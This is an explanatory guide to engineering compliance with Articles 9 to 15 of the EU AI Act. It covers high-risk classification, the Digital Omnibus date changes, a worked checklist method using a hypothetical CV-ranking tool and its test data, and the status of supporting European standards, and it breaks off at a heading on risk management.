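# Engineering compliance with Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act, and the European standards that support it

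## What Articles 9 to 15 require, of whom and from when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the harm they can do. It bans nine practices, places few requirements on most systems, and reserves its heaviest engineering duties for a middle group, the high-risk AI systems. Those duties, set out in Articles 9 to 15, govern how the maker of such a system handles risk, data, documentation, logs, information for customers and human supervision, and how accurate and secure the system must be. None of the seven articles applied yet in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their starting dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

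### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 decides which systems count as high-risk, and it works through two annexes.

Annex III lists uses of AI. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives the examples of CV-sorting software for recruitment and credit scoring for loans.

Annex I lists EU product laws. A system counts as high-risk by this route only if it is a safety component of a product that one of those laws covers, or is itself such a product. That law must also require a third party, independent of the manufacturer, to assess the product before sale. The Commission's example is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. Software that analyses blood samples can also qualify, because the regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices is on the list and requires third-party assessment for many such products.

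Articles 9 to 15 apply directly to products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Almost nothing in the Act applies directly to products under Section B, such as aircraft, and the EU plans to write matching requirements into the rules for those sectors.

A system listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task ahead of a human assessment. A provider relying on this exemption must record its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

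A hypothetical software company sells employers a tool that compares each job application with the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list of applicants. The company should plan for all seven articles. Although the recruiter still makes the decision, the company can't rely on calling the ranking preparatory, because that argument fails for tools that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including performance at work. Scoring candidates on how well they would do a job fits that definition closely.

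Other cases are harder, and official guidance on them has come late. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 6, with worked examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, and the final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's newsletter issue *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give authoritative interpretations of the Act.

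### Provider and deployer

The amended wording is easiest to follow in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the whole Act. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built a ranking tool for its own recruiters would be both.

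Articles 9 to 15 are mostly worded "high-risk AI systems shall", which leaves open who must act. Article 16(a) requires the provider to ensure that the system complies. Deployers have a separate, shorter set of duties in Article 26. The provider's location makes no difference. A company in California that sells its tool to a French employer is covered, and so is one whose customer is also outside the EU, if the tool's output is used in the EU.

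Another company can take on the provider's duties, for example by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. This example comes from a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. If a recruitment agency rebranded the ranking tool, the agency would be responsible for complying with Articles 9 to 15. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception could hurt a small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's general chatbot, because the chatbot's maker can put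 such a clause in its terms.

### The seven requirements and how strictly to read them

| Article | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Run a documented process, for as long as the system exists, that finds risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduces them to an acceptable level. |
| 10 | Data governance | Develop the system on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias. |
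| 11 | Technical documentation | Before sale, write the documents that let an authority judge whether the system complies, and keep them up to date. |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Build the system so that it automatically logs the events that people need to trace how it worked. |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Make the output understandable to deployers and supply instructions that state the system's purpose, performance and limits. |
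| 14 | Human oversight | Design the system so that the people in charge of it can understand, monitor, override and stop it. |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, of resilience to errors and of resistance to attack, and hold it throughout the system's life. |

Articles 9 to 15 set no minimum accuracy or maximum error rate. Under Article 8, a system must comply with them "taking into account" its intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art in AI.

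The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as set out in the provider's own documents, which include sales material as well as the manual. If the provider describes the ranking tool in the manual as an aid for sorting applications to office jobs, but advertises it in a brochure as a way to find the best surgeon for a hospital, it has given the tool a second intended purpose, and the tool's data and tests must cover that purpose too.

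The state of the art changes over time, and Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions, does not define it. On an ordinary reading, "generally acknowledged" means that a provider need not adopt a technique that exists only in a few research papers, but cannot defend a method that the field has abandoned as inadequate. Measures that satisfied Article 15 at launch may therefore fall short some years later. Article 8 also requires the provider to take account of its Article 9 risk management when meeting the other requirements, so a more serious risk calls for stronger measures.

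Technical standards are meant to turn these requirements into something a development team can work from. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the Commission's request to support EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference, a system that meets the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. This is called presumption of conformity. Using the standards is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them must make its own case that it has met each requirement worded with "appropriate" or "sufficiently".

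### The new dates, and why the EU moved them

Under the original Act, the duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The Omnibus, signed on 8 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of those dates. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the hiring tool, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

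The lawmakers explained in the recitals that they moved the date because standards were late, as were the common specifications and guidance that might have stood in for them. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act relies on. According to the recitals, these delays had made compliance a heavier burden than expected, and keeping the old date risked a significant rise in costs. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

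Under the recitals, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in good time, but the new dates in the amended Article 113 are fixed and apply even if it does not. A provider that waits for every standard before starting work risks missing those dates unless they are postponed again.

Besides moving dates, the Omnibus banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The Omnibus also lets more companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation and widens the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. It gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole supervision of most systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider or another company in its group developed. If the hiring company licenses its language model from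 an unrelated firm, it will normally answer to a national authority.

### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market before its starting date stays outside the Act's high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified that the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model lawfully went on sale or into service. Later units of the same model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. If the company first sells its ranking tool in October 2027, it can still sell that version to new customers in 2029 without having met Articles 9 to 15. A rival that launches a near-identical tool in January 2028 has to meet all of them from the first day.

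Under a recital of the original Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". The Act defines the latter as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition fits systems that predate the rules badly, because they never went through an initial conformity assessment and so have no plan to compare the change with. The recital also refers to changes of intended purpose, whereas Article 111(2) refers only to design. Article 111 sets no threshold for how much retraining ends the exemption, which is a problem for a vendor that, for example, retrains its ranking model every quarter. The cautious course is to assume that a new model, or a new type of input data, ends it.

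Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has never changed. A city council that recruits with a 2026 version of the tool therefore has a deadline that a private employer using the same version does not. The 2030 date applies only to older systems, and one that first goes on sale after December 2027 must comply at once, whoever buys it.

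### What the Omnibus took out of scope

All three changes of scope concern the Annex I route, so they do nothing for the hiring tool.

The narrower definition of "safety component" affects the most products. A component has always counted if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers health and safety. The Omnibus now specifies that a safety function exists only where the provider intends the component to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency, performance tuning or non-safety quality control no longer qualifies, but the failure test still applies. A program that reduces a boiler's energy use is therefore excluded unless a fault in it could make the boiler overheat. Manufacturers will still have to analyse what happens when a component fails before they can claim that Articles 9 to 15 do not apply.

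Machinery moved from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so the seven articles no longer apply to it directly. Most of their content is due to apply through the EU's Machinery Regulation instead. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation that reflect the same part of the Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can rely on the harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

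For the products that remain in Section A, the Commission can now limit particular duties in Articles 9 to 15, and in Articles 17 to 25, where the product law already protects people equally well or better. The overall level of protection must not fall. The Commission must adopt these decisions by 2 August 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 2028, but the published law has 2027. Parliament and the Council of member state governments then have three months to object, and can extend that to six. A maker of medical devices may therefore learn only in February 2028 which duties it can drop, half a year before the rest begin to apply.

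### Fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fines, and member states write the detailed penalty rules within those limits. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, a provider that breaches its Article 16 obligations, which include meeting Articles 9 to 15, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the banned practices, the maximum is €35 million or 7%.

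For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps". Orrick describes these as firms that have outgrown the small-company definition but employ fewer than 750 people, with turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. A hiring-software company with 600 staff and a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €3 million for breaching Articles 9 to 15, while one with the same turnover but 1,000 staff could be fined up to €15 million.

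## Turning a legal clause into a testable requirement

Articles 9 to 15 mostly describe results, and leave the provider to decide how to achieve them and how to check that it has. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces this to the way legislators chose which uses to call high-risk. They judged risk in the abstract, so each provider still has to assess and quantify the risks of its own system to comply.

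The Act does not prescribe a method for turning its clauses into requirements that a team can build and test. The method below comes from ordinary requirements engineering, the part of software development that defines what a system must do. It produces a checklist in which each row starts with a phrase from the Act and ends with evidence of compliance.

### The example system and its test data

One of the European Commission's draft examples closely resembles the hypothetical hiring tool. It describes a recruitment agency's tool that searches job boards and CV databases and produces a shortlist. The Commission classes this tool as high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers recruitment, and finds that none of the exemptions apply.

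Suppose the company sets aside 2,000 old applications that it did not use to train its model. Experienced recruiters mark each applicant as qualified or unqualified for the job, without seeing the tool's ranking. The tool then ranks all the applicants, and the company counts them as shortlisted if they place above the point where recruiters normally stop reading.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
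| Applications | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 240 | 640 |
| Qualified applicants on the shortlist | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| Unqualified applicants on the shortlist | 60 | 26 | 86 |

### The seven steps

1. Split the clause into single duties. One sentence of law often holds several, and a provider can meet one while breaching another. Article 9(8), as it stands in AESIA's *Risk management guideline* (2025), a guide from Spain's AI supervisor, contains four. The provider must test at suitable points during development, and in any event before the system goes on the market or into service. It must define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before it tests, and they must suit the intended purpose.

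2. Fix the intended purpose in a sentence or two that name the users, the people affected and the limits. A vague purpose makes every later test ambiguous.

3. Write a verifiable requirement, meaning one that a tester from outside the team could declare met or unmet. "The ranking works well" fails this. "The tool places qualified applicants for office jobs on the shortlist" is something that a tester can measure.

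4. Choose a control, the technical or organisational measure that carries out the requirement. A promise to test is a weak control. Release software that refuses to publish an untested model is a much stronger one.

5. Set the acceptance criterion before testing, including what happens at the boundary. In one worked example, AESIA's guide brings a risk score down to 4 and describes it as "below" a limit that is also 4. A criterion should state whether an equal score passes.

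6. Name the evidence and its owner. The evidence is a dated document or log that someone else can retrieve, and the owner is one person or post, since a team rarely notices that nobody has updated a file.

7. Say when to check again. A calendar date is not enough, because retraining the model can make last month's result worthless. The row should also list the events that trigger a new check.

The first step involves some legal reading, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows one way to do it. It interprets one commitment in the code for general-purpose AI models, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considering the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the rule. It compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns it into recommendations, including a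 detailed checklist. The code doesn't govern high-risk systems, but a provider can use the same sequence to interpret Articles 9 to 15.

### Article 9(8) as a complete row

The company first needs a metric. The harm that matters most here is that no recruiter reads a qualified person's application, so the company measures the share of qualified applicants that the tool shortlists, separately for men and women. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this harm. The tool sorted 1,724 of the 2,000 applicants correctly, or 86.2%, but a tool that shortlisted nobody would still score 68% because it would correctly reject all 1,360 unqualified applicants.

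It then needs a threshold. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold". A sensible reading is a minimum rate and how sure the provider must be that the system reaches it. Suppose recruiters working by hand, under normal time pressure, find 60% of the qualified applicants. The company decides that the tool must do at least as well, and that the lower end of a 95% confidence interval must reach 60% in both groups. A confidence interval is a range around the measured rate that allows for chance in which applications were sampled.

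For women, the measured rate is 150 out of 240, or 62.5%. A common approximation for the lower end is *p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of qualified applicants. That gives 0.625 − 1.96 × √(0.625 × 0.375/240), or 56.4%. The tool fails the test because the lower end is below 60%, even though the measured rate is above it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Duty | Article 9(8), second sentence: test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. |
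| Intended purpose | Rank applications for office jobs, for recruiters who make the decision themselves. |
| Requirement | Before each release, the company tests whether the tool shortlists qualified applicants, using a metric and threshold that it approved before the test. |
| Control | The release software blocks any model version without a test plan that predates the test and a report that shows a pass. |
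| Acceptance criterion | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of qualified applicants shortlisted is 60% or more, for men and for women. |
| Reason for the choice | Recruiters find 60% by hand. The company rejected overall accuracy because a tool that shortlists nobody scores 68%. |
| Evidence | Test plan with approval date, versions of the model and test data, results, signed decision. |
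| Owner | Head of testing. The compliance manager approves the plan. |
| Result | Men: 75.0%, lower end 70.8%, pass. Women: 62.5%, lower end 56.4%, fail. |
| Decision | Block the release, rework the model and test it on fresh applications. |
| Next check | At every retraining, before the company offers the tool for a new type of job, and at least every six months. |

The timing duties in the first sentence of Article 9(8) need a row of their own, with the test log as evidence.

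The words "prior defined" in the clause matter here because, if the company had looked at the results first, it could have pooled men and women to get a pass. The tool shortlisted 70.3% of all qualified applicants, and the lower end of the confidence interval, 66.8%, is high enough to pass. The company could also have dropped the confidence interval. An approval date earlier than the test run takes little effort to record and is evidence that the company did neither.

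The fresh applications matter for a similar reason. The tool had to find 159 of the 240 qualified women in the sample to pass, and it found 150. Developers who know which women it missed can tune the model until it finds nine more of them, without making it any better at finding qualified women among the next employer's applicants.

### Recording choices about open wording

Some terms in the Act cannot be measured, however carefully a team splits the clause. The most common is "appropriate". Another is in Article 9(5)(a), which requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". For these terms, the row ends in a reasoned decision. The provider records the options it considered, what it found out about each, which it chose and why it rejected the others. It also records who decided and what new facts would lead it to reconsider.

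After the failed test, for example, the hiring company might compare three changes: retraining the model on a broader set of applications, moving the cut-off so that recruiters read further down the list, and removing an input such as gaps in employment. If it rejects the second, it should give a reason specific enough for an authority to examine and challenge, such as "In a two-week trial, recruiters stopped reading at the same point wherever we put the cut-off", rather than just "not feasible".

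It is less clear how far cost can count as a reason. AESIA's guide allows an organisation to apply measures in proportion to the risk, the effect on the organisation and the cost of implementation. But the phrase "technically feasible" does not refer to cost, so read literally, it includes a fix that works but costs a lot. Article 9(3) softens this a little by limiting the article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. It is safer to use cost to choose between measures that work about equally well, and not to leave a serious risk in place because of cost alone. A provider that relies on cost should record the figure beside the remaining risk.

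### Published checklists

In March 2022, Luciano Floridi, Matthias Holweg and colleagues published capAI, an early attempt to turn the planned Act into a procedure, using the Commission's 2021 proposal. It combined an internal review protocol covering a system from design to retirement, a summary datasheet for the planned EU database, and an optional scorecard for customers. Legislators later rewrote much of the proposal, so capAI is now useful mainly as an example of how to organise such a review.

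AESIA's guides are newer and much more detailed. They come from Spain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies try out the rules on their own systems with help from the authorities. The programme began in April 2025 and included a simulated conformity assessment. That December, AESIA (2025) released two introductory guides, thirteen technical guides and a checklist tool. According to AESIA's *Resources for using AI* (2025), the guides are not binding, but the Commission's working group will use them as a basis for European guides. Several of the examples suit the hiring company well because one of the running use cases is a system that recommends employees for promotion.

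The tool is a set of twelve Excel workbooks, one for each requirement the sandbox covered. AESIA's *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* (2025) explains how they work. They cover Articles 9 to 15, as well as quality management, post-market monitoring and the handling of serious incidents. Each workbook links suggested measures to the paragraphs of the relevant article. For each link, the company enters how difficult the measure would be and how mature it is. The maturity scale runs from "Not documented or implemented" to "Documented and Implemented", with a separate value for measures the system doesn't need. The workbook turns the answers into a work plan. Companies can add their own measures, which in the sandbox went to the Spanish digital ministry for approval.

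AESIA expected the European standards to set out what a provider must do, and wrote its guides to cover how. Their level of detail varies. For Article 9(8), the risk guide's table of correspondences leads to two short paragraphs on when to test. Elsewhere the guide repeats that metrics and thresholds must fit the intended purpose, and refers readers to separate guides on accuracy and robustness for the tests themselves. The accuracy guide, *Guía de precisión*, has a section on selecting metrics. A provider therefore has to assemble a row like the one above from several documents. All these texts predate the Omnibus. AESIA promised to update them once lawmakers had approved it, so a provider should check the revision date, which was 10 December 2025 in the first editions of the risk guide and the manual.

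Researchers have analysed the same articles in terms of risk. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) extracts the sources of risk that Articles 9 to 15 address without naming them. A company can compare the resulting reference list with the risks it already manages. The list can help it decide which rows a checklist needs, but contains no controls or acceptance criteria for filling them in. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) examines the choices a developer has to make to meet a single requirement, accuracy.

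### The Commission's missing guidelines

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to develop guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which would outrank any national guide in practice. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (2025) reported that the Commission's AI Office told member states in September 2025 that it would issue guidance on classification separately from guidance on the obligations. That December, the Commission included guidelines on the high-risk requirements in its list for 2026, which is reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Cypriot repost.

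In its May 2026 draft on classification, the European Commission still described the guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 as forthcoming, and it does not appear to have published them by early December. Its newest document on high-risk systems is a draft template for deployers. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November, opened a consultation that runs until 15 January 2027. A week later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed the template but no guidelines for providers.

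A provider starting now will therefore fill in many rows based on its own reading of the law. If it marks those rows, it can check them first when the guidelines arrive.

### Whether checklists reward paperwork

Critics of checklists object that people learn to complete the form, and that a complete form is then mistaken for a safe system. AESIA's tool has this weakness. One of its measures requires a company to define metrics and test against them. If the hiring company ran its test and found that the hiring tool failed for women, it could still truthfully enter "Documented and Implemented" for that measure, because the scale has no value for a failed test. The risk guide's promotion example has a similar problem. The risk of leaking employees' data falls from 12 to 4 once the company adds access controls, but the new score is an assumption. Nobody in the example tests the controls by trying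 to get at the data, and the detail is left to a spreadsheet.

AESIA built the scale to plan work at the start of a project, and its risk guide separately recommends indicators that measure whether a control is effective. The remedy is to make those indicators compulsory. Every row must end in a test result or a reasoned decision, and a row with neither stays open, however many documents it lists. Under that rule, the hiring company cannot close its Article 9(8) row with a well-written test plan, because the row contains a failure that blocks the release.

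The rule doesn't prevent a provider from setting itself an easy test. With a threshold of 50%, the same tool would have passed, and the row would have looked just as complete. Recording the reason for the threshold gives some protection, because the company would have to explain why a tool that may find fewer qualified people than its recruiters do is good enough. Having someone other than the developers approve the threshold also helps. Neither safeguard covers a risk that has no row in the checklist, and a team that fills in its checklist diligently may be slower to notice such a risk. A list of risk sources from outside the company can partly address this, as can complaints from rejected applicants if someone compares them with the checklist.

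## How European standards gain legal effect, and which were ready by December 2026

The hiring company set its own 60% threshold, and an authority could later decide that it was too low. Following a harmonised standard can lower that risk, because the provider then uses methods that experts from across Europe have agreed and the Commission has accepted. A standard has this legal effect only after its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, a step called citation. In October 2026, EN 18286 became the first standard cited for the AI Act, but it mainly supports a duty outside Articles 9 to 15.

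### From request to citation

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, a decision that lists the standards it wants and sets conditions for their content. The current request for high-risk AI systems, known as M/613, is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It asks CEN and CENELEC, which could have refused, for standards on ten subjects. Eight of these match Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects under Article 15. The other two are quality management for providers (Article 17) and conformity assessment (Article 43), the procedure that shows a system meets the requirements before it goes on the market. Article 11 has no separate subject, but the other standards must cover it fully, particularly the one on quality management.

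Where applicable, the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". The request also defines the state of the art, which the Act does not, as technical capability that is based on consolidated findings of science and experience and regarded as good practice. It need not include research still at an experimental stage. This definition is meant for the people who write the standards and does not bind providers, but a provider can cite it to support its own reading of Article 8.

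Joint Technical Committee 21, or JTC 21, writes the drafts. CEN and CENELEC say they set it up in June 2021 and that the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. A company that wants to influence the drafts applies to its national standards body to send an expert. Organisations from more than 20 countries take part, according to the secretariat's slides for member state officials (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025).

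Commission officials attend the meetings but have no vote and do not write the text. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven officials had registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. It also said that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the requirements' level of detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

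When a draft is mature, CEN and CENELEC open the enquiry. The national standards bodies publish the draft, invite comments from anyone, and vote. Normally JTC 21 then revises the text, and the national bodies vote again on the final version in the Formal Vote. If the draft passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European Standard, its prefix changes from "prEN" to "EN", and the national bodies put it on sale.

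The Commission then compares the finished standard with the Act and with its own request. For AI it relies on its own staff, from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, although it can hire outside consultants. The assessors use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and it should not interpret the law. Its requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. This last criterion suits physical products, such as pressure valves, better than AI systems, because much of the AI Act, including Articles 9 and 17, tells providers how to organise their work. The Commission has since cited a quality management standard, so it evidently does not treat the criterion as an obstacle to standards about a provider's organisation.

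If the standard passes, the Commission cites it. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

### What a cited standard proves

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. An authority can still challenge the hiring company's tool, for instance by running its own tests, but it has to show where the tool falls short of the law. Without the presumption, the company has to persuade the authority that its test method was appropriate.

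The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. To show which ones those are, every harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the law. M/613 calls this Annex Z, though it is usually labelled Annex ZA. The annex must also list any relevant requirements that the standard leaves out or covers only in part. The example entries below are for an imaginary standard on data.

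| Provision of the Act | Clauses of the standard | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(f): examine the data for possible bias | 7.2 to 7.5 | Full |
| Article 10(3): use sufficiently representative data | 6.3 | Partial: training data only, not test data |
| Article 10(4): take account of the place and setting where deployers will use the system | None | Not covered |

If the hiring company follows clauses 7.2 to 7.5, an authority must presume that it has examined its data for bias as the Act requires. The company still has to justify its choice of the 2,000 old applications it used for testing, because clause 6.3 covers only training data. It gets no help with the third row, so if it trained the tool on applications to German employers and sells it in Portugal, it has to make its own case that the data suit Portuguese applicants.

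M/613 also provides that the Act's definition of a term prevails over a different one in a standard, and that a clause that only refers to another standard cannot claim to cover the legal requirements which that other standard addresses. A provider therefore can't rely on one standard's cross-references to cover those requirements. It has to obtain and follow the other standards, and check that the Commission has cited each one.

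The citation is for EN 18286:2026, so a revised edition would not give a presumption of conformity until the Commission had assessed and cited it.

### Working without a cited standard

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write common specifications, which are its own technical rules and give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. It can do so only if two conditions are met. First, the standards bodies must have refused the Commission's request, missed its deadline, departed from its terms or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard covering the relevant requirements, and no such reference can be expected within a reasonable period. The missed deadlines already satisfy the first condition. The second is a matter of judgement, and the longer the drafts take, the easier it is to argue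 that the wait is unreasonable.

Providers need a stronger justification to depart from common specifications than from harmonised standards. A provider that does not follow common specifications must justify that its own solution meets the requirements to at least an equivalent level, whereas one that does not follow a harmonised standard loses only a convenient form of proof.

In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission said it was not planning common specifications at that stage and could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. It made no commitment in the reply to act if the standards were not delivered.

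For most of Articles 9 to 15, the provider's only option so far is its own solution. Annex IV of the Act requires a provider that has applied no cited standards to describe in detail, in its technical documentation, how it meets the requirements. The completed checklist rows from the previous section can form the core of that description. A provider can also follow a draft or uncited standard and say so. This brings no presumption of conformity, but it is some evidence of accepted good practice and may save work later if the text doesn't change much.

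International standards have the same limited value unless CEN and CENELEC adopt them or build on them. The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, could support Article 17 and concluded that it could not. According to the reply to the Ombudsman, the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for. If the hiring company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it can reuse many of the procedures behind it, but it still has to show separately that it meets Article 17.

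### Missed deadlines and a shorter route

The Commission made its first request for standards, M/593, while the AI Act was still a proposal. In September 2024, seven months before the April 2025 deadline, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission replaced M/593 with M/613 on 23 June 2025, aligning the conditions with the final Act and keeping the same ten subjects.

The decision set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC also had two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan and the finished standards were due at almost the same time. The secretariat's slides of September 2025 give the deadline as August 2026, but the decision gives it as August 2025. The slides attribute the delay to the complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts on the committee who had never drafted a standard before joining.

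At a joint meeting on 14 to 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then show them to the working groups for final comments. Second, a draft that received a positive vote at enquiry could be published without a Formal Vote. JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start work on immediately after publication.

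The announcement does not name the six drafts. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's note from the following month, says they cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Providers most need help with these subjects when complying with Articles 10 and 12 to 15.

### Where each standard stood

The stages shown in the table for the draft standards come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The third column matches each standard to the Act by subject, and only Annex ZA of each standard's final text can confirm the match.

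| Number | Subject | Article served | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 | Adopted 12 July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft in July 2026, out for comment in Germany from September to November |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft, July 2026 |
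| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | 15 | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | Draft, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging (international standard) | 12 | Draft, July 2026 |

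The Luxembourg sheet does not distinguish drafts that the national bodies have voted on from drafts they have not yet seen. A provider that needs to know which kind a draft is can ask its national standards body, which runs the enquiry in its own country.

#### How much EN 18286 covers

CEN and CENELEC have published EN 18286, which supports compliance with Article 17. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the policies and procedures by which a company controls how it develops, checks and documents its AI. The standard applies in every sector, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* describes it as intended mainly for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La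 Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

EN 18286, the quality management standard, does very little for Articles 9 to 15. The most likely exception is Article 11, because under M/613 technical documentation was to be covered mainly in that standard. A provider should check its Annex ZA before relying on it for Article 11. Article 17 also requires the quality management system to include the risk management system from Article 9. But because of the rule on cross-references, a clause in EN 18286 that only refers to the risk management standard gives no presumption of conformity with Article 9.

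The hiring company could use EN 18286 to show that it has a procedure for approving test thresholds in advance, but the standard would not help it show that 60% is suitable.

#### The missing standard on accuracy and robustness

JTC 21 has renumbered some of its work, so references from one standard to another can be misleading. The bibliography of EN 18286 gives the title of 18229-2 as "Accuracy and robustness". The Luxembourg sheet, from the month CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, lists 18229-2 as "Transparency".

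The bibliography reflects an older plan with two parts. Part 1 was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 later split Part 1 into three parts, and transparency became the new Part 2.

The Luxembourg sheet has no general entry for accuracy or robustness. The closest is prEN 18281, which covers only computer vision and so does not apply to a tool that reads job applications. However, the sheet lists only 17 of the committee's 35 projects, and M/613 still covers both subjects, so the work on them probably continues under another project number. Until a draft appears, most providers have no European text on the general requirements for accuracy and robustness, and have to use international standards that carry no presumption of conformity.

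#### The second round on risk management

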